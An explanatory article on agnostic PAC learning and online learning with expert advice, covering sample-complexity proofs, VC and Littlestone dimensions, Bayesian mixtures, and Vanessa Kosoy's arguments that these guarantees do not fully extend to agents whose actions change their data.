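# Agnostic and online learning without a true hypothesis, and whether their guarantees extend to agents

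## Agnostic PAC learning: guarantees relative to the best hypothesis available

Agnostic learning is the part of statistical learning theory that studies learners with no exactly correct hypothesis to choose. A typical example is a program that uses two test results to classify patients as ill or healthy. It chooses from a set of simple rules, none of which exactly describes how the body works. The theory's two main branches are agnostic PAC learning, which concerns data drawn at random, and online learning, which bounds a learner's regret on any sequence of data.

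In both agnostic and online learning, theorems guarantee that a predictor will do nearly as well as the best hypothesis available to it. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, accepts this guarantee as sufficient for prediction but argues that it is not enough for agents, whose actions change what they later observe. Learning theorists have also proved theorems about agents, and the dispute is over how far those theorems answer her objection.

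### Realizability and the grain of truth

A hypothesis class H is the set of predictors, policies or world models that a learner can choose from or compare itself with. In the simplest case, each hypothesis h is a rule that labels every input 0 or 1. If the loss function assigns 1 to a wrong label and 0 to a right one, the expected loss L(h), or true error, is the probability that h mislabels a fresh example. The setting is realizable if some hypothesis in H has a true error of zero.

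Bayesian learning has a version of this condition. A Bayesian learner starts from a prior, an assignment of probabilities to hypotheses. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an introduction to a framework that grew out of Kosoy's research, defines a prior with a "grain of truth" as one that gives the true hypothesis a probability above zero. If the prior has a grain of truth, a theorem of Blackwell and Dubins guarantees that the learner's predictions eventually match the real probabilities, at least for the course of action it actually follows. Without a grain of truth, the prior is misspecified and the predictions may never converge on the truth.

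We should expect misspecification because a learner must compute a hypothesis's predictions to use it, and no learner can carry out a computation bigger than itself. The learner is only a small part of the physical world, so an exact model of the world would have to include an exact model of the learner and of everything else. The post calls this obstacle irreflexivity.

A commenter on the post objected that a learner can sometimes identify a hypothesis without running it. Suppose a black box takes in a graph and returns either the size of its largest clique (a set of nodes all joined to one another) or the size of its largest independent set (a set of nodes with no joins between them). Both quantities are infeasible to compute for large graphs, but one query is enough to tell which the box returns. If it is given a graph of n nodes, all joined to one another, and returns n, it is measuring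 cliques. The example is sound, but it works only because somebody had already narrowed the possibilities to two, one of which was correct. A reply in the same thread makes roughly this point. It is very implausible that anyone could write down a feasibly learnable class that contains an exact description of the universe.

### The definition, and a proof for finite classes

Leslie Valiant's 1984 model of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning assumed realizability. David Haussler published a more general model in 1992. In *Toward Efficient Agnostic Learning* (1994), Kearns, Schapire and Sellie adopted most of Haussler's model and explained the word "agnostic" by saying that the designer of a learning algorithm "may have no prior knowledge about the target function".

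The definition runs as follows. Let D be any probability distribution over pairs of an input and a label. A class H is agnostic PAC learnable if there is an algorithm, and a sample size m(ε, δ) for every accuracy ε and failure probability δ between 0 and 1, such that from m independent draws from D the algorithm outputs, with probability at least 1 − δ, a hypothesis ĥ with

L(ĥ) ≤ min L(h) + ε,

where the minimum runs over all h in H. The sample size depends on ε and δ and never on D, so one number serves for every distribution. That includes distributions in which two patients with identical test results have different illnesses and no rule could be right about both. The price is that the standard is relative. If the best rule in H errs on 30% of patients, a learner with ε = 0.05 may err on 35% and still count as a success.

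The natural algorithm is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which outputs the hypothesis that makes the fewest mistakes on the sample. L_S(h) denotes the share of the m examples that h gets wrong. When H is finite, the proof that ERM works takes four steps.

1. Fix one hypothesis h before looking at the data. Its sample error L_S(h) is then an average of m independent zeros and ones with mean L(h). Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far such averages stray, gives a probability of at most 2 exp(−mε²/2) that L_S(h) and L(h) differ by more than ε/2.
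2. ERM picks its hypothesis after looking at the data, so step 1 doesn't apply to the winner directly. The remedy is to cover every hypothesis at once. By the union bound (the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances), the probability that any hypothesis in H strays by more than ε/2 is at most 2|H| exp(−mε²/2), where |H| is the number of hypotheses.
3. This probability is at most δ as soon as m ≥ 2 ln(2|H|/δ)/ε².
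4. Now compare two minimizers: ĥ, which has the lowest error on the sample, and h*, which has the lowest true error. If no hypothesis strays by more than ε/2, then L(ĥ) ≤ L_S(ĥ) + ε/2 ≤ L_S(h*) + ε/2 ≤ L(h*) + ε. The middle inequality holds because ĥ made the fewest mistakes on the sample.

No step uses the size of L(h*), which is why the proof needs no true hypothesis.

With 1,000 hypotheses, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives 2 ln(200,000)/0.0025, so 9,765 examples suffice. The size of the class has little effect because the formula depends only on its logarithm, and a million hypotheses would raise the number to just 15,292. Accuracy has a larger effect, since halving ε quadruples the sample.

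In the realizable case, 231 examples are enough for the same 1,000 hypotheses, because a single mistake rules a hypothesis out. A hypothesis with true error above ε makes no mistakes on m examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than exp(−εm). By the union bound, m ≥ ln(|H|/δ)/ε examples are therefore enough. An agnostic learner can't discard a hypothesis for one mistake, because the best hypothesis makes mistakes too. It has to distinguish between error rates such as 30% and 35%, which takes a number of examples proportional to 1/ε².

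The 1/ε² sample size is a worst case over all distributions. *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (2026) instead studies how fast the error falls as the sample grows under a fixed distribution. It proves that the error of ERM on a finite class approaches that of the best hypothesis exponentially fast. Under any one distribution, there is a fixed gap in error between the best hypothesis and the next best. Once the sample is large enough to resolve that gap, a wrong choice is exponentially unlikely by Hoeffding's inequality. But the gap may be tiny, and the learner doesn't know it in advance, so the result can't be used to plan a sample size.

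### Infinite classes and the VC dimension

Many useful classes are infinite. One example is the class of all rectangles on a chart of blood pressure against age, where each rectangle predicts illness for the patients who fall inside it. A union bound over hypotheses gives no useful guarantee for such a class, so the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension replaces |H|. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way.

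A class shatters a set of inputs if its hypotheses can produce every possible labeling of the set. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Threshold rules on a line, which label everything below some cut-off 1 and everything else 0, have dimension 1. They shatter any single point but no pair, because none of them can label the left point 0 and the right point 1. Axis-aligned rectangles have dimension 4. They shatter some sets of four points but no set of five, because a rectangle that contains the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest points must also contain the fifth. The number of parameters is not a reliable guide to VC dimension. For example, the class of rules that round a sine wave to 0 or 1, with frequency as the only parameter, has infinite VC dimension.

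A class is learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite, in both the realizable and the agnostic setting. To see why finite dimension is necessary, suppose H shatters a set of 2m inputs. Suppose also that inputs are drawn uniformly from that set and labeled by a rule picked at random from all the possible labelings. A learner with m examples has seen at most half of the inputs and can only guess on the rest, so it errs on at least a quarter of the inputs on average. At least one labeling must therefore give an average error that high. Some hypothesis in H produces that labeling, so the learner fails on a realizable problem. If the VC dimension is infinite, this happens at every sample size.

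In the other direction, two hypotheses that give the same labels to every input in the sample count as one in the union bound. Sauer's lemma limits the number of distinct labelings: a class of dimension d produces at most (em/d)^d labelings of m points once m is larger than d. Rectangles produce at most about 42 billion labelings of 1,000 patients, while the number of possible labelings has 302 digits. The logarithm of the count grows roughly like d log m, while the exponent in Hoeffding's inequality grows like m, so the union bound tends to zero as m grows. (The full proof also compares the sample with a second, imaginary one, because true error depends on inputs outside the sample.) *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) calls the result a "wysiwyg" guarantee, in which the error on the sample is a good indication of the true error for every hypothesis in the class.

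Agnostic learning requires on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε² examples, compared with (d + log(1/δ))/ε in the realizable case, though ERM may need an extra factor of log(1/ε) on the d term in the latter.

That leaves classes whose best hypothesis is nearly right. Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, settled this case up to a constant factor. Write L* for the error of the best hypothesis and k for d + log(1/δ). After n examples their learner has an error of at most

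L* + C(√(L*k/n) + k/n),

and a lower bound of the same form shows that no learner can improve on this by more than a constant. When L* is zero only the fast k/n term remains. Otherwise the slower square-root term takes over at around n = k/L*, which for L* = 0.01 and k = 9 means 900 examples. A learner with a nearly right class thus progresses at the realizable rate to begin with, and slows down once the sample is large enough for the flaw in the class to matter. The theorem is about rates only. The constant C is 700 million, so for realistic samples the bound is empty. The learner is also "improper", meaning that the rule it outputs need not belong to H, and Mathiasen and colleagues note that the known bounds for ERM are worse by logarithmic factors.

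### What the guarantee leaves out

The error of the best hypothesis in the class is called the approximation error, and more data cannot reduce it. The bounds above concern only the estimation error, which is the learner's excess error over that best hypothesis. Kearns and colleagues acknowledged that when the target is too complex, "even this best approximation may incur significant error". For example, suppose a coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, but the learner's only hypotheses are that each flip is independent, with some constant chance of heads. Its estimate of that chance will converge to one half. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* counts this as a reasonable approximation, which it is for long-run frequencies. But it doesn't help predict the next flip, which the alternating pattern fully determines.

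A bigger class lowers the approximation error but raises the estimation error, and the shattering argument rules out using the class of all possible rules on an infinite set of inputs. Someone therefore has to choose H from knowledge of the problem, and the theorems hold even if that choice is poor.

Even if a sample of 9,765 examples contains enough information to pick out a good hypothesis, there may be no fast way to find it. Kearns and colleagues proved that, for classes of moderate VC dimension, anyone with an efficient agnostic learner could use it to build an efficient learner that withstands an adversary who corrupts a share of the examples proportional to ε. Earlier work indicated that only very limited classes have efficient learners that can do this. Kearns and colleagues also found evidence that agnostic learning is intractable even for rules as simple as "A and B and not C".

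The guarantee also depends on how the data are generated. Step 1 of the proof needs independent draws, and the conclusion concerns fresh draws from the same distribution D. Suppose a coin gives one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. At the end of every run, a learner that estimates the chance of heads from past frequencies will assign a probability of about two thirds to the side that won't appear in the next run. Its past error doesn't predict its future error, however much data it has seen.

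In *Learning with Simulators*, Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues (June 2026) drop the assumption that inputs are independent. Their model draws a sequence of T inputs from a process in which each input may depend arbitrarily on the earlier ones. The learner guesses the label of each input in turn and sees the correct label after each guess. Its regret is the number of mistakes it makes minus the number that the best hypothesis in the class makes on the same sequence. Two other assumptions replace independence. First, the learner has a simulator, a program that generates sample sequences from a process close to the real one, where closeness is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for a perfect simulator. Second, a single labeling function, fixed before the inputs are drawn, supplies all the labels.

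If that function belongs to the class, a learner with a perfect simulator and T sample sequences from it has regret that grows only like d log T. In the agnostic case, Voitovych and colleagues prove that learning is impossible with a simulator that only generates whole sequences from scratch, even if the simulator is perfect and the class is thresholds, which has dimension 1. For any such learner, there is a process and a labeling that force regret proportional to T. In the classical theory, by contrast, dropping realizability requires more examples but never makes a learnable class unlearnable. If the simulator can continue a sequence from any given beginning, as a language model continues a text, agnostic learning becomes possible again, with regret of order √(dT(1 + KL)).

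One theorem gives a single algorithm that learns any class of finite VC dimension d under every process that a computer could sample within a given polynomial time limit, without knowing which process it faces. The algorithm's regret over T rounds is of order d log T plus a term that doesn't grow with T but is exponential in the length of the shortest program that generates the process within the time limit. But the theorem requires the true labeling function to be in the class. The algorithm relies on a universal simulator that covers all such processes. This simulator can generate whole sequences efficiently, but under standard cryptographic assumptions no efficient method can continue its output from a given beginning, so this approach does not extend efficiently to the agnostic setting. Efficient agnostic results exist for narrower families, such as systems in which each state is an unknown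 matrix times the previous state plus random noise.

The most general treatment of inputs has therefore required assuming that the labels are realizable. The work also assumes that the learner cannot influence its data. The labeling function "does not change in response to the learner's predictions", and the entire sequence of inputs is drawn before the learner makes its first prediction.

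## Prediction with expert advice: regret bounds for any sequence of data

Regret bounds for prediction with expert advice don't depend on how the data are generated. The sequence may be random, follow a fixed rule or come from an opponent who knows the learner's algorithm. Blackwell and Hannan studied such problems in the 1950s. Computer scientists returned to them in the late 1980s as a model of online learning, in which a learner makes a prediction and gets feedback in each round. The standard textbook is *Prediction, Learning, and Games* by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006).

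### The prediction game and external regret

The game has T rounds and N experts. An expert is any source of predictions, such as a person, a formula or a hypothesis from a class. In each round the forecaster receives the experts' predictions, makes its own, and then learns the outcome. The same loss function scores the forecaster and the experts. For example, each expert might state a probability p of rain, with a loss of |p − y|, where y is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't.

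The forecaster's external regret is F − E*, where F is the forecaster's total loss and E* is the total loss of the best expert. This comparator is the same expert in every round, and its loss is computed on the outcomes that actually occurred. The forecaster aims for regret to grow more slowly than the number of rounds T, so that the average regret per round tends to zero.

In the realizable case, one unknown expert is always right. If the predictions are yes or no, the forecaster can follow the majority of the experts that have made no mistakes so far. Each time the forecaster errs, at least half of those experts have erred too and are dropped. With N experts, it therefore makes at most log₂ N mistakes, which means at most six for 100 experts.

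If no expert is perfect, this method may eliminate them all. A safer rule is to halve an expert's weight after each mistake and follow the weighted majority. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that the forecaster then makes at most about 2.41(m* + log₂ N) mistakes, where m* is the number made by the best expert. That is a poor guarantee if the best expert is wrong 30% of the time. No deterministic yes-or-no forecaster can make its regret per round vanish on every sequence. An opponent who knows the algorithm can make it wrong in every round, but if one expert always predicts yes and another always predicts no, one of the two is wrong at most half the time. The remedy is to let the forecaster give intermediate predictions, such as probabilities, or choose its predictions at random.

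### The exponentially weighted forecaster

The exponentially weighted forecaster gives expert i the weight exp(−ηE_i), where E_i is that expert's total loss so far and η is a positive learning rate. It predicts the weighted average of the experts' predictions. Convexity of the loss function means that the loss of an average prediction is at most the average of the individual predictions' losses. If the loss function is convex and losses lie between 0 and 1, a suitable η guarantees regret of at most √((T/2) ln N) on every sequence, where T is the number of rounds and N is the number of experts.

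The proof tracks the total weight W. Every expert starts with weight 1, so W starts at N. After T rounds, W is at least the weight of the best expert, exp(−ηE*). Therefore

ln(W_T/W_0) ≥ −ηE* − ln N.

But W has to shrink whenever the forecaster suffers a loss. Each round multiplies an expert's weight by exp(−η × its loss), so it multiplies W by the weighted average of these factors. By a lemma of Hoeffding, the logarithm of that average is at most −η times the weighted average loss, plus η²/8. By convexity, the forecaster's own loss is no greater than the weighted average loss. The logarithm is therefore at most −η times the forecaster's loss, plus η²/8. Adding up the rounds gives

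ln(W_T/W_0) ≤ −ηF + Tη²/8.

Putting the two inequalities together,

F − E* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

Setting η = √(8 ln N/T) makes the two terms on the right equal, and their sum is √((T/2) ln N).

With 100 experts and 10,000 rounds, the regret is at most about 152, or 0.015 per round. As in agnostic PAC learning, the bound depends on the number of comparators only through its logarithm, and halving the regret per round takes four times as many rounds. The proof doesn't require any expert to be good or the rounds to be independent.

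Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove that no forecaster can improve on this bound in general. The choice of η requires knowing T in advance, but a forecaster that lowers η over time has a regret bound only about twice as large. If the best expert's total loss E* is small and known in advance, another choice of η gives a regret of at most √(2E* ln N) + ln N. If the best expert loses 100 over the 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 35. Mathiasen and colleagues' result for random data has the same pattern.

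For yes-or-no predictions, the forecaster can pick one expert at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and copy its prediction. The forecaster's expected loss is then the weighted average loss, so the same bound holds in expectation. With probability at least 1 − δ, the actual loss exceeds the expected loss by at most √((T/2) ln(1/δ)), which is 152 in the running example with δ = 0.01.

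### Bayesian updating as a special case

Now suppose that each expert assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes and is scored by logarithmic loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. The unit of this loss is the nat. An expert that gave the outcome 50% loses 0.69 nats, and one that gave it 1% loses 4.6.

Under this loss, an expert's total loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the entire sequence. With η = 1, its weight exp(−E_i) is therefore that probability, which statisticians call the likelihood. If the experts start with weights π_i that sum to 1, instead of each starting with weight 1, expert i's weight becomes π_i times its likelihood. This is Bayes' rule with prior π, before normalization. The forecaster's prediction is therefore the Bayesian prediction, the average of the experts' probabilities weighted by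 the posterior.

The regret bound now takes one line. The probability that the mixture gives to a sequence is the sum of π_i × (likelihood of i) over all experts, which is at least π_k × (likelihood of k) for any single expert k. Taking negative logarithms,

loss of the mixture ≤ loss of k + ln(1/π_k).

The penalty ln(1/π_k) doesn't grow with the number of rounds. With 100 equally weighted hypotheses it is 4.6 nats in total, and even for a hypothesis with a prior of one in a million, the penalty is only 13.8 nats. The √T term disappears because the logarithm of the total weight now falls by exactly the forecaster's loss in each round. The bound also holds for countably many hypotheses.

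Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi describe an equivalent problem in gambling. A bettor has 100 advisers for a long series of horse races. If the bettor gives each adviser 1% of the capital to bet with and never moves money between them, the bettor's final fortune is at least 1% of what the best adviser would have ended with if given all of it, whatever the odds and whichever horses win.

Learning theorists therefore see Bayesian prediction as safe without a true hypothesis. Unlike the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, the mixture bound doesn't need a grain of truth. It is weaker in that it only compares losses, but it holds on every sequence for every hypothesis with positive prior weight. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi call small regret on arbitrary sequences a "robustness requirement" for a statistical model that may not describe nature perfectly. They avoid calling their own method "Bayesian" because they don't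 treat the initial weights as beliefs about what is true.

### A worked example: coin flips in runs

The sequence of doubling runs from the previous section shows what this does and does not guarantee. The first ten runs, of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 flips, alternate between heads and tails and total 1,023 flips, of which 341 are heads. The hypotheses are all the coins with a fixed bias, and the prior is uniform over the biases. The Bayesian mixture is then Laplace's rule, which assigns probability (h + 1)/(n + 2) to heads on the next flip after h heads in n flips.

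There are uncountably many biases, so each has prior weight zero and the one-line bound doesn't apply directly. But Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove that Laplace's rule loses at most ln(T + 1) more than the best fixed bias on any sequence of T flips. Here the bound is ln 1024, or 6.9 nats, and the actual excess is about 3.3 nats.

| Predictor | Total loss in nats |
|---|---|
| 50% for heads on every flip | 709 |
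| Best fixed bias (one third for heads) | 651 |
| Laplace's rule | 654 |
| 99% for "same as last time" | 52 |
| Equal mixture of the last two | 53 |

Laplace's rule thus easily meets its guarantee but still predicts badly. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, the source of this example, concludes that the rule never yields a good approximation on this sequence. This is consistent with the theorem because no fixed bias does well here either. The "same as last time" predictor assigns 50% to each side on the first flip and 99% to a repeat on every later flip. Its loss is 4.6 nats on each of the nine changes of side and about 0.01 nats on each repeat.

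Adding this predictor to the prior solves the problem. With a prior weight of one half, the mixture's loss is only 0.7 nats more than the predictor's, and with a weight of one in a million the mixture's total loss would still be only 66 nats. But somebody has to think of including the predictor, because the guarantee only bounds the mixture's loss relative to the predictors in the prior.

### Infinite classes and the Littlestone dimension

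The bound √((T/2) ln N) gives no guarantee for an infinite class. Finite VC dimension is enough to make a class learnable from independent draws, but not from arbitrary sequences. For example, thresholds on a line have VC dimension 1 and are among the easiest classes to learn from independent draws, but they are unlearnable online.

Suppose an adversary first presents the number 1/2 and chooses its label by a coin flip. If the label is 1, the cut-off must be above 1/2, and the adversary presents 3/4 next. If the label is 0, it presents 1/4. The adversary keeps presenting the midpoint of the interval where the cut-off could still lie and flipping a coin for the label. The learner can only guess, so its expected number of mistakes in T rounds is T/2. But some threshold fits all the labels, so the expected regret is at least T/2. Independent draws prevent this because they don't get steadily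 closer to the cut-off.

Nick Littlestone identified the relevant measure of size in 1988. It uses binary trees with an input at each node, where the input's label determines which branch to take. A class shatters such a tree if, for every path from top to bottom, some hypothesis gives all the labels along it. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest tree that the class shatters. Unlike with the VC dimension, later inputs may depend on earlier labels. The midpoints above form a tree of unlimited depth, so thresholds have infinite Littlestone dimension.

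Littlestone treated only the realizable case, where his learner makes at most d mistakes if the dimension is d. The learner keeps the hypotheses consistent with the labels so far and predicts whichever label would leave a set of higher dimension. The sets left by the two labels can't both keep the old dimension, because their trees would then combine into a deeper one. Each mistake therefore lowers the dimension by at least one.

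Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz (2009), in *Agnostic Online Learning*, extended the theory to data that no hypothesis fits. They replace the infinite class with a finite set of experts. For every choice of at most d rounds out of T, one expert runs Littlestone's algorithm but reverses its prediction in the chosen rounds, and updates as if the reversed prediction had been correct. For any hypothesis in the class, Littlestone's algorithm would err in at most d rounds if that hypothesis supplied the labels, so the expert that reverses exactly those rounds agrees with the hypothesis throughout. There are at most (eT/d)^d experts, so the exponentially weighted forecaster has a regret of at most √((T/2) d ln(eT/d)). Sauer's lemma is used in much the same way for independent draws. Anderson and Benedikt (2025) report in *Logical perspectives on learning statistical objects* that later work removed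 the logarithm, leaving a bound of order √(dT).

For classes of yes-or-no rules, finite Littlestone dimension is the condition for online learning in both the realizable and the agnostic setting. Thresholds fail this condition, but the failure is less serious in practice. A computer that stores cut-offs as 64-bit numbers has at most 2⁶⁴ distinct thresholds, so the bound for finite classes gives a regret of at most 471 in 10,000 rounds.

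### Ryabko's comparison of realizable and non-realizable prediction

When the hypotheses are random processes instead of yes-or-no rules, dropping realizability can make a learnable class unlearnable. Ryabko (2010), in *On the Relation between Realizable and Nonrealizable Cases of the Sequence Prediction Problem*, considers arbitrary classes of processes, each of which can either generate a sequence or serve as a predictor of one. He poses three problems:

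- In the realizable problem, a process in the class generates the data, and the learner's probabilities must approach the true ones.
- In the non-realizable problem, any process may generate the data, but the learner has to succeed only when some predictor in the class succeeds.
- In the fully agnostic problem, the learner must do as well in the long run as the best predictor in the class, whatever generates the data.

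How the three problems relate depends on the measure of success. One measure requires the learner's probabilities for the whole future to converge to the true ones, as in the Blackwell–Dubins theorem. Under this requirement, any solution to one problem solves the other two, but no learner can meet it even for the class of all coins with a fixed bias.

A weaker measure scores only forecasts of the next symbol, using their KL divergence from the true probabilities, averaged over time. Two predictors' scores differ by their expected difference in logarithmic loss per round, so the agnostic problem becomes one about regret. Ryabko proves that, under this measure, the non-realizable problem is strictly harder than the realizable one, and the fully agnostic problem is harder still.

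His first counterexample has one process for every infinite sequence t of zeros and ones. At step n the process follows t with probability 1 − 1/(n + 1), and after its first departure it produces fair coin flips forever. The probability that it is still following t after n steps is 1/(n + 1). Data from any process in the class therefore eventually become fair coin flips, and a learner that always predicts 50% solves the realizable problem.

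Now let the data be the sequence t itself. The process built on t predicts it with a total loss of only ln(n + 1) over n steps. But no single learner can do this for every t. For any learner, there is a sequence in which the learner gives each symbol a probability of at most one half, so it loses at least ln 2 per step on that sequence.

The gap also appears in less artificial classes, such as stationary processes, whose statistics don't change over time. A known predictor succeeds whenever a stationary process generates the data, but Ryabko shows that no predictor can match the best stationary process on all data. For processes with finite memory, where the next symbol's probabilities depend on a limited number of past symbols, a Bayesian mixture solves the fully agnostic problem. The mixture only needs to include the countably many processes with rational parameters, because these approximate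 all the others.

Ryabko (2016), in *Things Bayes can't do*, shows that for some uncountable classes, one predictor has sublinear regret on any data, while every Bayesian predictor with a prior on the class has linear regret. The Bayesian predictors' regret per round is at least a constant, and *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors* (2016) shows that this constant is the same for every such prior. This can't happen in the realizable case, because if any predictor succeeds there, so does some mixture over countably many members of the class.

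*Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (2020) attributes the failure to the size of the class, which is so large that the weight of each member has to shrink exponentially. The otherwise harmless penalty ln(1/π_k) then grows in proportion to T. Other ways of combining predictors from the class, including expert-advice algorithms, fail on the same example. The theorists' case for Bayesian prediction therefore holds for countable classes and for those that a countable set approximates well, but not for every class.

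### Limited feedback and opponents who react

The exponentially weighted forecaster has to know how well every expert would have done. Herrmann (2022), in *Prediction with expert advice applied to the problem of prediction with expert advice*, recommends the method to policy makers whose experts disagree, but only for questions whose answers they can later check. A learner that chooses actions often has less information. For example, a doctor who gives a patient one of several drugs sees how the patient responds to that drug, but not how the patient would have responded to the others. Learning theorists call this bandit feedback, after the slot machines known as "one-armed bandits", because a gambler sees only the payout of the machine just played.

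The Exp3 algorithm adapts exponential weights to this case. It picks one of K actions at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights. If it picks action i, which had probability p_i, and suffers a loss ℓ, it records an estimated loss of ℓ/p_i for that action and zero for all the others. The estimates are right on average, since an action's loss is counted with probability p_i and magnified by 1/p_i. But a single estimate can be far above 1, so Hoeffding's lemma no longer applies. The proof uses the inequality exp(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2 instead, and the expected squares of the estimates, weighted by p_i, add up to at most K per round. If the losses are fixed in advance, the expected regret is at most

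(ln K)/η + ηTK/2,

which is √(2TK ln K) for the best η.

For 100 actions and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 3,035, or 0.30 a round, which is twenty times the bound with full feedback. Matching the full-feedback figure of 0.015 a round would take 400 times as many rounds. Regret per round still tends to zero, but the bound now depends on the number of actions K itself as well as on its logarithm.

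The outcomes may also depend on the forecaster's past choices. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi give the stock market as an example. They contrast this with an oblivious opponent, such as the weather, who fixes the whole sequence before the game. With full feedback, the bound for the randomized exponentially weighted forecaster holds against both kinds of opponent.

External regret is an odd standard, however, when the opponent reacts. If a trader's large purchases push up the price of a share, external regret compares the trader with someone who never bought, but at the pushed-up prices. Policy regret uses the prices that the comparator's own behavior would have led to, and small external regret doesn't imply small policy regret. In 2006, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi acknowledged a related limitation, that their framework has no states to represent the interaction between a decision maker and the source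 of the data. They wrote that this had so far prevented a general theory of both prediction and sequential decisions.

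## Kosoy's arguments that these guarantees do not suffice for agents

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), an overview of her research program, Kosoy writes that "there is a rich theory of nonrealizable learning" for offline learning, where the learner gets a fixed sample, and for online learning. But she considers reinforcement learning, where an agent acts, collects rewards and influences what it observes next, the part of learning theory most relevant to agents. She calls the non-realizable case of reinforcement learning "much less understood", although there are some results.

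Kosoy also sees a gap in the theory of passive observation. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Appel and Kosoy (2020) name a theorem of Shalizi's as the best non-realizable result they could find for Bayesian inference. The theorem assumes that the data come from an ergodic process, roughly one that settles into stable long-run statistics. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy objected that physical systems do this at thermodynamic equilibrium, and that everything interesting in the real world happens away from equilibrium. The regret bound for Bayesian mixtures does not need this assumption, but it covers only forecasts of the next outcome, and an agent also has to predict the distant results of its actions.

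The arguments below come from Kosoy and from people who have studied her program. Some of the replies come from her critics or from Kosoy herself, and the rest follow from theorems that learning theorists proved for other purposes.

### Actions change later data

External regret does not account for the fact that an agent would have seen different data if it had acted differently. Kosoy makes this point in general terms, and the repeated prisoner's dilemma is a standard illustration.

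In each round, two players choose to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose the learner's opponent plays tit-for-tat, so it cooperates in the first round and then copies the learner's previous move. Over 100 rounds, the two simplest strategies compare as follows.

| Learner's strategy | Payoff | Best fixed action against the same opponent moves | External regret | Policy regret |
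|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 104 | Defect: 104 | 0 | 196 |
| Always cooperate | 300 | Defect: 500 | 200 | 0 |

The defector has zero external regret, while the cooperator has a lot. But the cooperator could never have earned the 500 points it supposedly missed, because tit-for-tat would have retaliated from the second round on. Whatever the opponent does in a given round, defecting earns at least 1 point more than cooperating, so each act of cooperation adds at least 1 to the regret against "always defect". Any learner whose external regret per round tends to zero must therefore defect in almost every round, and against tit-for-tat it ends up with about 1 point a round instead of 3.

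Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that a learner can even achieve low external regret by increasing its comparators' losses. It only has to find an action that always makes the opponent assign the maximum loss to every action in the next round, and keep playing it.

The reply is to bound policy regret instead, which Arora and colleagues show how to do when the opponent has limited memory. An opponent has memory m if its response depends only on the learner's current action and the m actions before it. Tit-for-tat has memory 1. The learner divides the T rounds into batches of τ rounds, with τ greater than m. It repeats one action throughout each batch, then passes the average loss to an ordinary bandit algorithm such as Exp3, which chooses the action for the next batch.

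After the first m rounds of a batch, the opponent remembers only the current action, so it behaves as if the learner had always played that action. Only the first m rounds of each batch can mislead the learner. If R(J) bounds the bandit algorithm's external regret over J rounds, the policy regret against any fixed action is at most

τR(T/τ) + mT/τ + τ.

Longer batches reduce the second term but increase the first. With Exp3, the best batch length grows like T^(1/3) and the policy regret like T^(2/3). In a million rounds against tit-for-tat, batches of 47 rounds guarantee an expected payoff of at least 2.78 a round, close to the cooperator's 3. The bound guarantees nothing in a game of only 100 rounds.

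No such bound is possible for opponents with unlimited memory. Any learner has some action y that it plays first with positive probability p. The opponent can assign a loss of 1 in every later round if the learner opened with y, and a loss of 0 otherwise. Over T rounds, the learner's expected loss is about pT, while always playing any other action would have lost nothing. The learner's external regret is still zero, because after the first round the loss never depends on the current action.

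De Farias and Megiddo (2004) faced the same problem in *Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoffs for Experts Algorithms in Reactive Environments*. Their learner also follows one expert for many rounds at a time, and its average reward eventually matches the value of the best expert. They define an expert's value as the average reward it can secure from any point onward, whatever happened before. They don't use the average reward it would earn if followed from the start, because in some environments every non-trivial learner makes "fatal mistakes" before it can find out what that reward would be.

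Against tit-for-tat, cooperation has a value of 3, because one round of it is enough to make the opponent cooperate again. Against an opponent who never forgives a defection, its value is 0, since the learner may already have defected. The guarantee then ensures only the 1 point a round that defection earns, although a learner that had cooperated from the start would have earned 3.

Policy regret bounds thus answer Kosoy's objection for opponents who forget. But she stresses in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that traps, or irreversible mistakes, are an especially acute problem when there are other agents, because other agents have memory.

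### The best option may be one that the learner never tries

Another of Kosoy's examples is a bandit problem with one arm for each number from 0 to 1. Each arm gives a fixed reward between 0 and 1, and the learner sees only the rewards of the arms it tries.

Suppose first that the reward is a polynomial of degree at most d in the arm's number. The rewards of any d + 1 arms then determine the whole function. If d is 2 and arms 0, 0.5 and 1 have rewards 0.2, 0.7 and 0.4, the reward of arm x must be 0.2 + 1.8x − 1.6x². The best arm is therefore 0.5625, with a reward of about 0.706.

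When the reward function is arbitrary, the arms the learner has tried give no information about the others. If one arm, drawn uniformly at random, gives a reward of 1 and all the rest give 0, the learner will almost surely never find it, and its regret is 1 in every round. Agnostic PAC learning avoids this problem because each labeled example shows the loss of every hypothesis.

Kosoy instead keeps the polynomials but treats them as partial descriptions. Each hypothesis now gives only a lower bound f(x) on the reward, where f is a polynomial of degree at most d. The learner's reward has to be at least as high as the peak of every correct lower bound. She proposes that in each round the learner take the most optimistic lower bound that fits the rewards so far and try the arm where that bound peaks. Either the reward is at least as high as that peak, or the learner can discard the bound. Kosoy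 expected this to converge quickly for small d but had not derived a rate.

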